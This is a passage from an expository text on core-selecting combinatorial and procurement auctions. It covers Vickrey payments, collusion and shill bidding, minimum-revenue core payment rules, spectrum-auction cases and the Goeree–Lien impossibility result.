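In a procurement auction, the auctioneer is a buyer who chooses the cheapest way to meet a requirement. Let J(S) be the lowest total cost when only the sellers in S take part. Karaca and colleagues prove that the Vickrey outcome is in the core, whatever the sellers bid and whoever takes part, if and only if J is supermodular, meaning that each seller saves the buyer less as more sellers join. The condition is supermodularity rather than submodularity because J is a cost.

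In one power-market example, a buyer needs either 100 megawatts of type A or 100 megawatts each of types B and C. Five suppliers offer 100 megawatts each.

| Supplier | Type | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $500 |
| 2 | B | $350 |
| 3 | B | $400 |
| 4 | C | $250 |
| 5 | C | $400 |

With honest bids, supplier 1 wins and receives $600, the cost of the next-cheapest plan, which uses suppliers 2 and 4. Now suppose suppliers 2 and 4 both bid $0. They win, at a reported cost of $0. If either were absent, the cheapest plan would cost $400, so each receives $400. The buyer pays $800, although supplier 1 would have done the whole job for $500. The colluding suppliers' true costs total $600, so together they make $200.

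In this example, the outcome under truthful bidding is in the core because there is only one winner. Collusion works because the losing suppliers can submit bids for which the outcome is outside the core. To deter this collusion, a designer has to require supermodularity for every possible set of bids, not just for the true costs.

Karaca and colleagues restore the condition by letting type A replace either B or C but not both, which makes supplier 1 less useful. Suppliers 2 and 4 then win with honest bids and receive $400 each. Losing suppliers can no longer gain by colluding, but the buyer now pays $800 even when bids are honest, as much as it paid under collusion before the restriction.

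For a single type of good, Vickrey payments lie in the core if each extra unit costs every supplier more than the last. This condition is plausible in some markets, but it excludes start-up costs. Transmission line limits can also violate supermodularity even when every supplier meets the condition.

Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms*, bound the damage when the condition fails. Their *supermodularity ratio* γ is the largest number for which, in every set of sellers and for every group within it, the cost increase from removing the whole group is at least γ times the sum of the increases from removing its members separately. A ratio of 1 means that the cost is supermodular. If γ is positive, sellers who would lose honestly can gain at most

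(1/γ − 1) × (the fall in the buyer's reported cost caused by their false bids).

At the false bids in the power market, γ is ½ and the reported cost falls from $500 to $0. The bound is therefore $500, compared with an actual gain of $200.

### A zero price in a government auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile carriers in its Incentive Auction. Carriers first won a number of interchangeable blocks in each area. An assignment stage then decided which particular blocks each winner received, and the FCC charged Vickrey payments for that stage.

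Maniyar uses data from a 2026 paper by Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov to describe the result in the area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin.

| Blocks | Winner | Winner's bid | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dish Network | $0 | $0 |
| B, C and D | T-Mobile | $3.5 million | $0 |
| E, F and G | U.S. Cellular | $8.7 million | $0 |

T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid $12.2 million between them and paid nothing. Dish had bid about $237,000 for block G and received block A.

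The rules required each winner's blocks to be adjacent, so T-Mobile could have B, C and D only if U.S. Cellular had E, F and G and Dish had A. U.S. Cellular's bid for E, F and G also kept Dish out of block G. Either carrier's bid was enough to keep Dish out, so removing only one would not have helped Dish, and neither carrier paid. Removing both would have given Dish block G. The carriers therefore correspond to bidders 2 and 3 in the two-item auction, and Dish corresponds to bidder 1.

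The FCC and Dish could have blocked this outcome by agreeing on a price for block G below $237,000. A core outcome would have required the two carriers together to pay only about $237,000, or 2% of what they had bid. Ausubel and Baranov found three areas with zero revenue in this auction.

Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), who helped design and run the auction, explain the FCC's choice in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*. The sale could close only if it raised enough money, and only revenue from the earlier stage counted towards that target. The FCC therefore wanted carriers to spend as little as possible on the assignment stage. That stage added about $136 million to gross proceeds of $19.6 billion. The paper calls this the first documented case of the zero-revenue problem that theorists had described 15 years earlier. When a regulator does not care which stage brings in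 the money, it recommends a rule that always selects from the core.

Because of Vickrey payments, the FCC also had to hide information. A bidder that knew which assignments were possible could raise a rival's payment at little or no cost to itself. Suppose one carrier has won four of the seven blocks A to G and a single rival has won the other three. The first carrier can only receive ABCD or DEFG. The FCC would still have let it bid on BCDE and CDEF, so that it could not work out how many rivals it had.

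### Bidders who both buy and sell

The results about gross substitutes assume that bidders only buy, but holders of spectrum, water rights or emission permits may want to sell some of what they own in the same auction. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, study auctions of divisible goods in which every bidder can buy or sell. There, gross substitutes is neither necessary nor sufficient for the Vickrey outcome to be in the core. The outcome can be outside the core even when there is only one good and revenue is positive.

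For example, an auctioneer has 6 units of one good. A bidder values q more units at aq − q²/2, where a is the bidder's marginal value at q = 0, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. A negative q means the bidder sells units. Bidders 1 and 3 have a = 14, and bidder 2, who already owns plenty, has a = 8.

| Participant | Trade | Vickrey payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | Buys 4 | Pays 36 | 12 |
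| Bidder 2 | Sells 2 | Receives 21 | 3 |
| Bidder 3 | Buys 4 | Pays 36 | 12 |
| Auctioneer | Supplies 6 | Receives 51 | 51 |

The auctioneer and bidder 3 have 63 between them, but they could create 66 if the auctioneer sold all 6 units to bidder 3, so they block. This happens because bidders 1 and 2 each add more value when the other is present, since one wants to buy what the other wants to sell. Removing bidder 1 lowers the total value by 12 and removing bidder 2 lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 12.

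If all three bidders had a = 12, each would buy 2 units and pay 19, and the outcome would be in the core. It would also be in the core if the bidders differed as before but the auctioneer had 12 units. Bidders 1 and 3 would then buy 6 units each, and bidder 2 would buy nothing.

Rostek and Yoder prove that the Vickrey outcome is in the core if bidders value an extra unit of each good equally before the auction and their patterns of substitution between goods are similar enough. They also prove that it is not in the core if bidders differ too much in either respect. Vickrey payments are therefore less likely to give a core outcome in an auction that mainly corrects a poor existing allocation, as the Incentive Auction did, than in one that mainly distributes new supply.

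The Vickrey outcome can be in the core even when goods complement each other. Suppose licences for Chicago and New York are worth more together. Bidders may still regard two packages as substitutes, one containing both licences and the other exchanging some spectrum in Chicago for some in New York. If they do, and every bidder takes a non-negative amount of each package in the best allocation, the auction works like an ordinary sale of substitutes and the Vickrey outcome is in the core.

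### The most equal core division

Even when the Vickrey outcome is in the core, it can leave the seller with no revenue. Suppose there are three identical licences and two buyers who each want one and value it at 10 and 8. Neither buyer keeps the other from getting a licence, so both pay nothing. The payoffs to the seller, buyer 1 and buyer 2 are (0, 10, 8). No group can block this outcome, because the seller has no other buyers.

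In *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, Maniyar looks for the fairest core outcome and counts the seller as a player like any other. When buyers are substitutes, the limits on groups follow from the limits on single buyers. The core then consists of every division of W(N) in which each buyer i gets between 0 and mᵢ and the seller gets the rest, which cannot be negative. Because only individual limits remain, one division in the core Lorenz-dominates all the others. It pays the seller an amount σ and pays each buyer either σ or mᵢ, whichever is smaller, where σ solves

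σ + (the sum over buyers of the smaller of σ and mᵢ) = W(N).

With the three licences, the most equal core division gives everyone 6, so buyer 1 pays 4 and buyer 2 pays 2. In another of Maniyar's examples, buyer 1 values good a at 60, and buyers 2 and 3 value good b at 40 and 30. Vickrey payments give the seller 30 and the buyers 60, 10 and 0. The most equal core division gives the seller 45 and the buyers 45, 10 and 0. Buyer 1 pays 15 instead of nothing, and the other buyers' payments don't change. The most equal core division always gives the seller at least an equal share of W(N), and it matches the Vickrey outcome only if Vickrey payments give the seller at least as much as any buyer.

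If buyers are not substitutes, a division can meet the individual limits without being in the core. In the two-item auction, these limits allow 6⅔ each for the seller and bidders 2 and 3, but the seller and bidder 1 could block that division. The most equal core division gives the seller 10 and bidders 2 and 3 each 5. Some other auctions where buyers are not substitutes have no most equal core division.

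An auctioneer who sees only reported values cannot rely on this division. If buyer 1 in the licence example reports a value of 5 instead of 10, σ falls to 4⅓ and buyer 1's price falls from 4 to ⅔. Maniyar therefore replaces the auction with bargaining among players who all know one another's values. The seller proposes a division, and the buyers respond in turn. A buyer who refuses keeps their goods and leaves with a guaranteed payoff of at least the smaller of their marginal contribution and the amount the seller claimed. The seller cannot gain by claiming too much, and every equilibrium in which players act optimally at each step leads to the most equal core division.

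The division also depends on who counts as one player. If the two licence buyers merged, they would get 9 instead of the 12 they get between them as separate players, and the seller would also get 9. A single buyer who wanted two licences would therefore have a reason to bid under two names, even though the outcome is in the core either way.

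## Auctions that always choose from the reported core

When buyers are not substitutes, an auction that always gives the goods to the bidders with the highest total value cannot both be strategy-proof and guarantee an outcome in the core. Governments that sell radio spectrum have often chosen the core over strategy-proofness. Their auctions accept bids for packages and pick the allocation with the highest total reported value, as a Vickrey auction does, but they set payments differently.

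For the outcome to be in the reported core, no winner may pay more than they bid, and every group T of winners must satisfy

(the total paid by T) ≥ (the most the other bidders could get from the goods if T were absent) − (what the other bidders get in the chosen allocation).

If T is a single winner, the right side is that winner's Vickrey payment. Core payments extend this to groups, so any group of winners together pays at least the loss that its presence causes everyone else. This is why bidders 2 and 3 in the two-item auction must pay at least 10 between them, although each one's Vickrey payment is zero.

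### Extra names and losing bidders

Day and Milgrom proved that an efficient auction is core-selecting if and only if no bidder can ever earn more than their Vickrey payoff by using shills. This payoff is what the bidder would earn by making one combined bid in a Vickrey auction.

To prove the theorem, take any set of reports and any group T of bidders. The auctioneer cannot tell whether the members of T are separate people or one bidder's false names. If they are one bidder, a combined bid in a Vickrey auction would earn that bidder m_T = W(N) − W(N − T). The theorem's condition therefore requires the payoffs of the members of T to add up to at most m_T. The previous section showed that if no winner pays more than they bid, an outcome is in the reported core exactly when every group of bidders meets this limit, so the theorem follows.

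This proof treats the reports as the bidder's real values. Karaca and colleagues give an argument that also covers lies. Suppose a group K submits any bids it likes while everyone else's bids stay the same. The core limits the group's payoff as computed from its own bids. Replacing those bids with the group's true values for the goods it wins gives

(K's true total payoff) ≤ (the highest total value if K bids honestly) − (the highest total value without K).

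If K is one bidder using several names, the right side is that bidder's Vickrey payoff. If K is a group of bidders who would all lose with honest bids, they add nothing to the total value and the right side is zero. Losing bidders therefore cannot profit together in a core-selecting auction, even if they pay one another, because the limit applies to their total payoff.

Under Vickrey payments, the two losing bidders in an earlier example could each bid 100 for an item worth 5 to them and pay nothing. A core-selecting auction would charge them at least 20 in total, the amount their rival offered for the pair. Karaca and colleagues give a similar case with three power generators. With honest bids, generator 3 supplies all the power for $260. If generators 1 and 2 both offer their power for nothing, Vickrey payments give them $140 each, $10 more than each one's cost. A bidder-optimal core-selecting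 rule pays them $70 each, $60 less than each one's cost.

The limit is much looser for a group that includes a winner. In the second-price auction with values of 10 and 8, the two bidders together add 10 to the total value, so the inequality lets them keep all 10, which they do if the losing bidder bids 0. Karaca and colleagues note that no mechanism can stop all the sellers in a procurement auction from raising their prices together. A single bidder may also still gain from using a shill, because the shill theorem only limits its payoff to the Vickrey payoff, and honest bidders in a core-selecting auction often earn less than that.

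### How much a false bid can gain

The same bidder can gain just as much with a single false bid. Suppose bidder i subtracts the Vickrey payoff mᵢ from the reported value of every package. The highest total that gives bidder i a package then falls from W(N) to W(N) − mᵢ, which equals W(N − i), the highest total without bidder i. If the auctioneer breaks the tie in bidder i's favour, bidder i wins and pays no more than the reduced bid, so its payoff is at least mᵢ. If bidder i subtracts slightly less than mᵢ, it wins without a tie-break.

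Since no false report can earn more than mᵢ, a winner's largest gain from misreporting is

(the Vickrey payoff) − (the payoff from honest bidding) = (the payment with an honest bid) − (the Vickrey payment).

Suppose the rule charges bidders 2 and 3 in the two-item auction 5 each. Their Vickrey payments are 0, so each could gain up to 5 by underbidding. Bidder 2 could bid just above 0, win, and leave bidder 3 to pay almost the whole 10. But this is safe only if bidder 2 knows the other bids. If bidder 3 bid 9 instead of 10 and bidder 2 bid ½, bidder 1 would win both items.

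First-price payments are in the reported core, but they give bidders the strongest incentive to lie, because an honest winner earns nothing. Day and Milgrom proved that a core-selecting auction always chooses a bidder-optimal outcome if and only if no other core-selecting auction reduces one bidder's largest gain from lying without increasing another's. When the Vickrey outcome is in the reported core, it is the only bidder-optimal outcome, and no bidder can gain by departing from honest bids.

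Otherwise there can be several bidder-optimal outcomes, and they can raise different amounts. Suppose five bidders compete for items A, B and C.

| Bidder | Package | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 |
| 2 | B | 10 |
| 3 | C | 10 |
| 4 | A and B | 10 |
| 5 | A and C | 10 |

Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, and their Vickrey payments are all zero. For the outcome to be in the core, bidders 1 and 2 must together pay at least 10, because of bidder 4's offer, and so must bidders 1 and 3, because of bidder 5's. Bidder 1 could pay 10 and bidders 2 and 3 nothing, or bidder 1 could pay nothing and bidders 2 and 3 could pay 10 each. Both outcomes are bidder-optimal, because no winner's payment can fall unless another's rises, but the seller receives 10 in the first and 20 in the second.

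The winners' largest possible gains from misreporting add up to the seller's revenue minus the Vickrey revenue. Choosing the core payments with the lowest total therefore minimises the sum of these gains. Day and Raghavan recommend this choice in *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*. The core payments with the lowest total form the *minimum-revenue core*.

### The payments nearest to Vickrey

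The minimum-revenue core can still contain many outcomes. Suppose one bidder offers 28 for item A, another offers 20 for item B, and a third offers 32 for both. The first two win because their offers total 48. Their Vickrey payments are 32 − 20 = 12 for A and 32 − 28 = 4 for B. They would pay 16 in total, although the losing bidder offered 32. Any payments that add up to 32 are in the minimum-revenue core, provided that the winner of A pays between 12 and 28 and the winner of B pays between 4 and 20.

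Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a rule that picks a single point by minimising the sum of squared differences from a reference point such as the Vickrey payments. In this example, the rule divides the shortfall of 16 equally, so the winners pay 20 and 12. Each pays 8 more than its Vickrey payment and could gain at most 8 from a false bid.

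Day and Cramton show that when several groups of losing bidders object, each winner's payment breaks down into a series of penalties. Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 offer 20 each for items A, B and C. Other bidders offer 10 for each single item, 28 for A and B, 26 for A and C, 23 for B and C, and 41 for all three. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, and their Vickrey payments are 10 each. The core payments nearest to these are 14, 14 and 13. All three winners pay a penalty of 3 on top of their Vickrey payments because of the bid for all three items, and bidders 1 and 2 pay 1 more each because of the bid for A and B.

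### Finding the payments without checking every group

The number of conditions doubles with each extra winner, so 20 winners form more than a million groups. One way to avoid listing them is to run an auction that always ends in the core. In *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe a design in which each bidder reports values to a proxy, usually a computer program, that bids for them in rounds. Whenever a bidder is not provisionally winning, the proxy makes the new bid that would give that bidder the highest payoff. The auctioneer then selects the best combination from all bids so far, with at most one per bidder. The auction stops when no proxy has a profitable new bid to make.

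The outcome is in the reported core because, by the end of the auction, each proxy has made every bid that its bidder would like at least as much as the final result. A blocking coalition would need a combination of such bids that the seller prefers, but the seller could already have chosen it. The same argument holds when bidders have limited budgets. In the auction with bids of 28, 20 and 32, the two winners raise their offers in parallel and pay about 16 each.

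Day and Raghavan compute core payments directly by *constraint generation*, which adds a group's condition only when the current payments violate it. With the quadratic rule, the calculation for the last example is as follows.

1. Start from the Vickrey payments of 10 each, which give the seller 30.
2. Find the best offer that any group could make to the seller. A winner would join a rival deal only if it left them as well off as they are now, so reduce each winner's bid by their current payoff. The winners' bids fall from 20 to 10, and the losers' bids stay the same. Then solve the allocation problem again. The highest total is 41, from the bidder who wants all three items.
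3. Since 41 is more than 30, add the condition that the three winners pay at least 41 together. The smallest revenue that satisfies this is 41, and the point nearest to the Vickrey payments is 13⅔ each.
4. Repeat the search with the winners' bids at 13⅔. The best offer is now 41⅔, made up of 28 for A and B from a losing bidder and 13⅔ for C from bidder 3. Add the condition that bidders 1 and 2 pay at least 28 together. The nearest payments are now 14, 14 and 13.
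5. Repeat the search with these payments. The best offer is 41, which equals the seller's revenue, so no group can block and the calculation ends.

The procedure needed only two of the four conditions on groups of two or more winners. Its last search rules out every possible blocking group with one run of the program that chose the winners. Choosing the winners is hard in the worst case, and Day and Raghavan show that finding a core outcome is NP-hard whenever finding the best allocation is. Their method was still fast in tests with up to 128 items and 500 bids.

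Karaca and colleagues used bids from a 2014 Swiss auction for reserve power in which 28 suppliers won. Solving the allocation problem once took 8 seconds, so checking every group of winners would have taken 68 years. Constraint generation finished in four rounds and 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing the Vickrey payments. With the bids held fixed, the buyer would have paid 2.53 million Swiss francs under Vickrey payments, 2.44 million under the core payments nearest to them, and 2.29 million if it had paid each winner what they bid. Paying winners their bids would cost more than this comparison shows, because suppliers would raise their bids under that rule.

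### When a higher bid lowers revenue

In a Vickrey auction, a seller can sometimes earn more by disqualifying a bidder. Day and Milgrom argued that minimum-revenue core payments remove this incentive, because the lowest revenue in the core never falls when a bid rises. In the two-item auction, for example, the seller collects 10 with or without bidder 3.

Lamy (2010) proved in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions: A Comment on Revenue-Monotonicity* that no bidder-optimal core-selecting auction can guarantee revenue monotonicity for general preferences when there are three or more goods. Every bidder-optimal rule does guarantee it if there are only two goods or if coalition worth is submodular.

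In the auction with five bids of 10, a higher bid can reduce revenue. Suppose bidder 1 bids only 2 for item A. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 still win, with bids totaling 22. Bidder 1 can pay at most 2, so bidders 2 and 3 must each pay at least 8 to match the offers from bidders 4 and 5, and the lowest core revenue is 18. If bidder 1 raises the bid to 10, bidder 1's payment alone can match both offers, so bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing and the lowest core revenue falls to 10. If the seller disqualifies bidder 1 instead, revenue rises to 20.

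Day and Milgrom's proof assumes that higher bids can only tighten the limits on what bidders receive, because they raise the worth of the coalitions that might block. But higher bids also raise W(N), the total to be divided. Here W(N) rises from 22 to 30, while the seller and bidders 3 and 4 can still create only 20. The most that bidders 1 and 2 can receive together therefore rises from 2 to 10, and the same is true of bidders 1 and 3. As a result, the largest total payoff for the three winners rises from 4 to 20. This increase of 16 exceeds the increase of 8 in W(N), so the seller's payoff falls by 8.

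A rule that charged bidders 2 and 3 the full 10 each would avoid the fall in this auction, but Lamy's theorem implies that it would fail in some other auction. The shill theorem and the result about losing bidders do not depend on the disputed claim.

### Small lies and large lies

Minimising the largest possible gain may be the wrong goal, because a bidder can get that gain only by bidding barely enough to win. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, argue that small reductions in bids matter more because they carry almost no risk. Suppose the bids are 28 for A, 20 for B and 32 for the pair, and the winner of A bids 27 instead of 28. The Vickrey payment for B rises to 5, the shortfall drops to 15, and the nearest core payments become 19½ and 12½. The winner of A saves ½ and would lose only if the rival bid for the pair were much higher.

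Their alternative is a *reference rule*, which picks the minimum-revenue core payments closest to amounts that may depend on the losers' bids but not on the winners'. For instance, the reference could be 16 for each item, half of the rival's 32. The winners then pay 16 each, and neither can change this with a slightly lower bid.

| Payment rule | Winner of A pays | Winner of B pays | Largest gains from a false bid | Saving from bidding 1 less |
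|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 28 | 20 | 16 and 16 | 1 and 1 |
| Nearest to Vickrey | 20 | 12 | 8 and 8 | ½ and ½ |
| Nearest to 16 and 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 and 12 | 0 and 0 |
| Vickrey (outside the core) | 12 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The sum of the largest gains is still 16 under the reference rule, as it is under every rule that selects from the minimum-revenue core. The reference rule also gives the winner of B a stronger incentive to tell a big lie. If that bidder's value were 14 instead of 20, they would pay their whole bid of 14 and the winner of A would pay 18. Bidding 1 less would then save the winner of B the full 1, so the total incentive for small lies would be the same as under the nearest-Vickrey rule. For auctions of this form, with any number of bidders for each item and for the pair, Erdil and Klemperer prove that some reference rule never has a higher total incentive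 to shade bids slightly and sometimes has a lower one.

The choice of payment rule can shift a lot of money between bidders. Erdil and Klemperer cite experiments simulating real auctions in which minimum core revenue was about ten times Vickrey revenue, so different rules could divide up to 90% of the total payments differently. They also cite experiments in which people mostly bid their true values under the nearest-Vickrey rule, which is some support for the rule even though it does not guarantee honest bidding.

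*Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, a later computer search, instead assumed that bidders respond strategically. It evaluated 366 rules in 31 settings and found some that beat the nearest-Vickrey rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

### Using what the auctioneer already knows

An auctioneer often knows something about bidders before the sale. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, by Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, uses this knowledge to reduce the temptation to lie. A Vickrey payment compares the auction with one in which bidder i is absent. The *weakest-type* payment replaces bidder i with the least competitive bidder consistent with what the auctioneer knows:

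(the highest total value with the weakest possible version of bidder i) − (what the other bidders get in the chosen allocation).

Since the first term does not depend on bidder i's own report, truthful reporting is still always best for the bidder. The bidder pays at least the Vickrey payment, and exactly that amount when the auctioneer has no useful information.

In the three-item auction with Vickrey payments of 10 each, suppose the auctioneer knows that bidder 2 values item B at 17 or more and bidder 3 values item C at 15 or more. The weakest-type payments are then 10, 17 and 15. They are just outside the core, because bidders 1 and 2 pay 27 for items that a rival would buy for 28. The nearest core payments above them are 11, 17 and 15. With these payments, only bidder 1 can gain from a false bid, and by at most 1. With the nearest-Vickrey payments of 14, 14 and 13, the bidders' largest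 possible gains add up to 11, and revenue is 41 instead of 43.

Knowledge of bidders' possible values can make a strategy-proof auction in the core possible where Vickrey payments would fall outside it. Prasad and colleagues prove that such an auction exists only if the weakest-type payments lie in the core. When they do, charging those payments gives one such auction, and there may be infinitely many others with lower payments. The proof assumes that the set of possible values is closed and convex.

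The experiments used artificial auctions with 64 or 128 goods and 250 to 1,000 bids. The auctioneer knew between 1 and 16 facts about each bidder. Each fact put a lower bound on a weighted sum of the bidder's values, set at between one half and all of the sum's true level. With 16 facts per bidder, the new rules closed almost half the gap between ordinary minimum core revenue and the total value of the goods to the winners. Incentives to misreport fell steadily as the number of facts grew.

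The weakest-type payments were in the core and the Vickrey payments outside it in only 2.0% of auctions with one fact per bidder and 4.2% of those with 16. In most cases, the new rules therefore reduced the temptation without removing it. In 7.5% of all the auctions, zero payments were already in the core, so any ordinary minimum-revenue rule collected nothing. Knowledge about the winners can still justify a positive price in those auctions.

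Computing weakest-type payments typically took 10 to 15 seconds in auctions with up to 500 bids, compared with about 3 seconds for Vickrey payments. The slowest case among the larger auctions took about 13 hours. The more serious limitation is that the experiments gave the auctioneer only true information. Prasad and colleagues leave open how to design such auctions when some of that information is wrong, and they consider realistic models of what auctioneers know the most pressing next step.

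### Spectrum sales and other uses

Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, tested Day and Raghavan's algorithm and planned to use it, with a quadratic rule, in three spectrum auctions in 2008. Prasad and colleagues list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum in core-selecting auctions, and report that the sales raised many billions of dollars. Erdil and Klemperer note that most of the early sales began with a stage in which the auctioneer raised prices and bidders responded with the quantities they wanted. The United States planned a core-selecting auction of airport take-off and landing slots but cancelled it.

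The revenue totals do not show how well the payment rules worked, because companies would have bid differently under other rules.

Researchers have proposed similar designs for electricity, online advertising and offshore wind sites. *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (Csáji and Csercsik, 2026) applies the idea to gas pipelines. A buyer needs capacity along a whole route, but European operators sell it in simultaneous auctions for separate parts of the network. In the proposed auction, bidders state where gas may enter the network and where they want it delivered, and a linear program finds the routes. If every buyer can use every source at the same price and does not care which source the gas comes from, Vickrey payments are in the core. When supply contracts or politics give buyers different access to sources, Vickrey payments can fall outside the core.

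For those cases, Csáji and Csercsik price each pipe's capacity at the value that one more unit would add, much as the workshop priced its wood and labour. These payments are always in the reported core, but bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting. The auctioneer earns money only from full pipes.

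## Where strategic bidding leads in core-selecting auctions

A core-selecting auction guarantees an outcome in the reported core. Whether that outcome is also in the true core depends on how bidders respond to the payment rule and on what they know about one another.

### Bidders who know one another's values

Suppose two items are for sale and everyone knows everyone else's values. Two local bidders each value a different item at 0.6, and a global bidder values the pair at 1 and a single item at nothing. The local bidders should win, because their combined value of 1.2 is more than 1, and the core requires them to pay at least 1 in total.

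If each local bidder bids 0.5, the global bidder bids 1, and ties go to the local bidders, then the local bidders win and pay 0.5 each. These bids are a Nash equilibrium of every core-selecting auction. A local bidder who bids less loses, and one who bids more still pays at least 0.5, because the other pays at most its bid of 0.5 and the two payments must total at least 1. The global bidder could win only by paying its full value.

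Each local bidder has lowered its bid by the 0.1 it will earn. This is a *truncation report*, which subtracts the same amount from a bidder's value for every package. In *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions*, an earlier version of their paper, Day and Milgrom show that for each bidder-optimal outcome in the true core, there are truncation reports that form an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction and give the same payoffs as that outcome. Here, payments of 0.45 and 0.55 give another such outcome.

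Other equilibria are much worse. Suppose both local bidders bid 0 and the global bidder bids 1. Under a bidder-optimal rule, the global bidder wins both items and pays nothing. Neither local bidder can profitably change its bid, since winning alone would cost it 1. Marissa Beck's Stanford dissertation, *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, characterises all the equilibria in which bidders know one another's values and do not randomise. Under every bidder-optimal core-selecting rule, as under Vickrey payments, these equilibria can produce any allocation, with any payments that leave nobody worse off than not taking part. Day and Milgrom's result therefore shows only that bidders can reach the true core.

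### Why private information rules out the true core

Bidders usually know their own values but can only guess at their rivals'. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each bidder makes the bid with the highest expected payoff, given the probabilities of the others' values and how they bid at each value. Goeree and Lien (2016) proved in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* that if an auction, with any payment rule, has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium whose outcome is always in the true core, then it must give everyone the same payoffs as a Vickrey auction.

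1. Every outcome in the true core is efficient, so the auction must always give the goods to the bidders with the highest total value, as a Vickrey auction does.
2. When two auctions allocate the goods in the same way, each bidder has the same expected payoff in both. This is *payoff equivalence*. Take a bidder who wants one item and wins with probability P(v) when its value is v. If its value were v + δ, it could copy the bid it makes at v, win just as often and earn δ more each time. Its expected payoff must therefore rise by at least δ × P(v). The reverse comparison shows that it rises by at most δ × P(v + δ). The probability of winning therefore determines how fast the expected payoff grows, starting from zero for a bidder who values nothing. The same argument works for packages.
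3. For every possible set of values, no bidder receives more in the core than its Vickrey payoff, so the seller never receives less than the Vickrey revenue.
4. By step 2, each bidder's payoff equals its Vickrey payoff on average, and by step 3 it is never higher. The two payoffs must therefore be equal, except perhaps at sets of values that have probability zero. The seller's revenue is then the same too.

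If the Vickrey outcome is outside the core with positive probability, no auction can guarantee an outcome in the true core in equilibrium. For example, when the two local bidders have values of 0.6 each and the global bidder has a value of 1, Vickrey payments leave each local bidder a payoff of 0.2, but the core allows them only 0.2 in total. An auction that reached the core here would have to give the local bidders more than their Vickrey payoffs at some other values to keep their expected payoffs at the Vickrey level. The core never allows a bidder more than the Vickrey payoff.

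A strategy-proof auction that always reaches the core must use Vickrey payments. Goeree and Lien proved that giving up strategy-proofness does not help an auction reach the core. They compare this result with Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot always trade efficiently. In both cases, participants must earn something from their private information. In an auction, this limits the seller's revenue, sometimes to less than the core requires.

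The theorem matters even when goods are substitutes. Suppose a seller has four identical licences and two bidders, each of whom values successive licences at 4, 3, 2 and 1, multiplied by a private factor that is close to 1 for both. Each should get two. In a Vickrey auction, each would pay about 3 for the pair. A market-clearing price must be at least about 2 per licence, or one of them would want a third, so each would pay at least about 4. Both outcomes are in the core, but the theorem implies that no auction can always produce market-clearing prices in equilibrium. In particular, bidders in an ordinary ascending auction cannot always do best by bidding for the licences they want at current prices.

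### What the theorem assumes

Most of the assumptions are needed for payoff equivalence. Bidders' private information must be independent, so that learning one's own value reveals nothing about anyone else's. If values are correlated, a bidder who copies the bid it would make at a lower value may face different rival bids than a bidder who really has that value, and so may not win equally often. Payoff equivalence can then fail, and an auction can sometimes produce a core outcome when the Vickrey outcome is outside the core.

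Zero must also be a possible value for a bidder, which fixes the starting point in step 2. The weakest-type payments in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* exploit cases where the auctioneer knows that some values are above zero.

Payoff equivalence requires bidders to be *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. Bidders who dislike risk also respond to the spread of payments. Against the same rival bids, a risk-averse bidder shades less than a risk-neutral one, because bidding lower saves a little money when the bid wins but increases the chance of winning nothing.

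The theorem also assumes that bidders play an equilibrium. If they reported their values truthfully even when they could gain by lying, every core-selecting auction would choose an outcome in the core defined by those values.

### Two local bidders and a global bidder

The theorem does not show how far the outcome of an actual auction will be from the core. Economists often study this distance with the *local-local-global model*, a version of the example above in which values are random. Each local bidder's value for one item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the global bidder's value for the pair is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. All three values are independent.

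Suppose the auctioneer uses the core payments nearest to the Vickrey payments. If the global bidder wins, it pays the sum of the local bids, which it cannot influence, so it bids honestly. But each local bidder wants the other to pay more of the amount needed to beat the global bidder.

Let local bidder 1 have value v₁ and bid b₁, and consider raising the bid by a small amount ε.

- The higher bid turns a loss into a win if the global bid is just above b₁ + b₂. This has probability ε/2, because the global bid is spread evenly over a range of length 2. Bidder 1 then pays its own bid and earns v₁ − b₁, so the expected gain is ε(v₁ − b₁)/2.
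- The higher bid also raises the payment by ε/2 if the local bidders were already winning and the global bid is above b₁. On average, this has probability equal to half the other local bidder's average bid, so the expected cost is ε/4 times that average bid.

At the best bid the two are equal, so v₁ − b₁ is half the other's average bid. Every local bidder therefore lowers its bid by the same amount d, and one with a value below d bids zero. The average bid is then (1 − d)²/2, and

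d = (1 − d)²/4, which gives d = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

Two local bidders with values of 0.6 each bid about 0.43. The result depends on the global bidder's value.

| Global bidder's value | Vickrey payments: winner and revenue | In the true core? | Nearest-Vickrey rule: winner and revenue | In the true core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Local bidders, 0.40 | No | Local bidders, 0.80 | Yes |
| 1.0 | Local bidders, 0.80 | No | Global bidder, 0.86 | No |
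| 1.5 | Global bidder, 1.20 | Yes | Global bidder, 0.86 | No |

In the first row, the core-selecting rule works as its designers intended. In the second, the local bids add up to only 0.86, so the wrong side wins. In the third, the local bidders rightly win but pay too little, since they would have paid up to 1.20.

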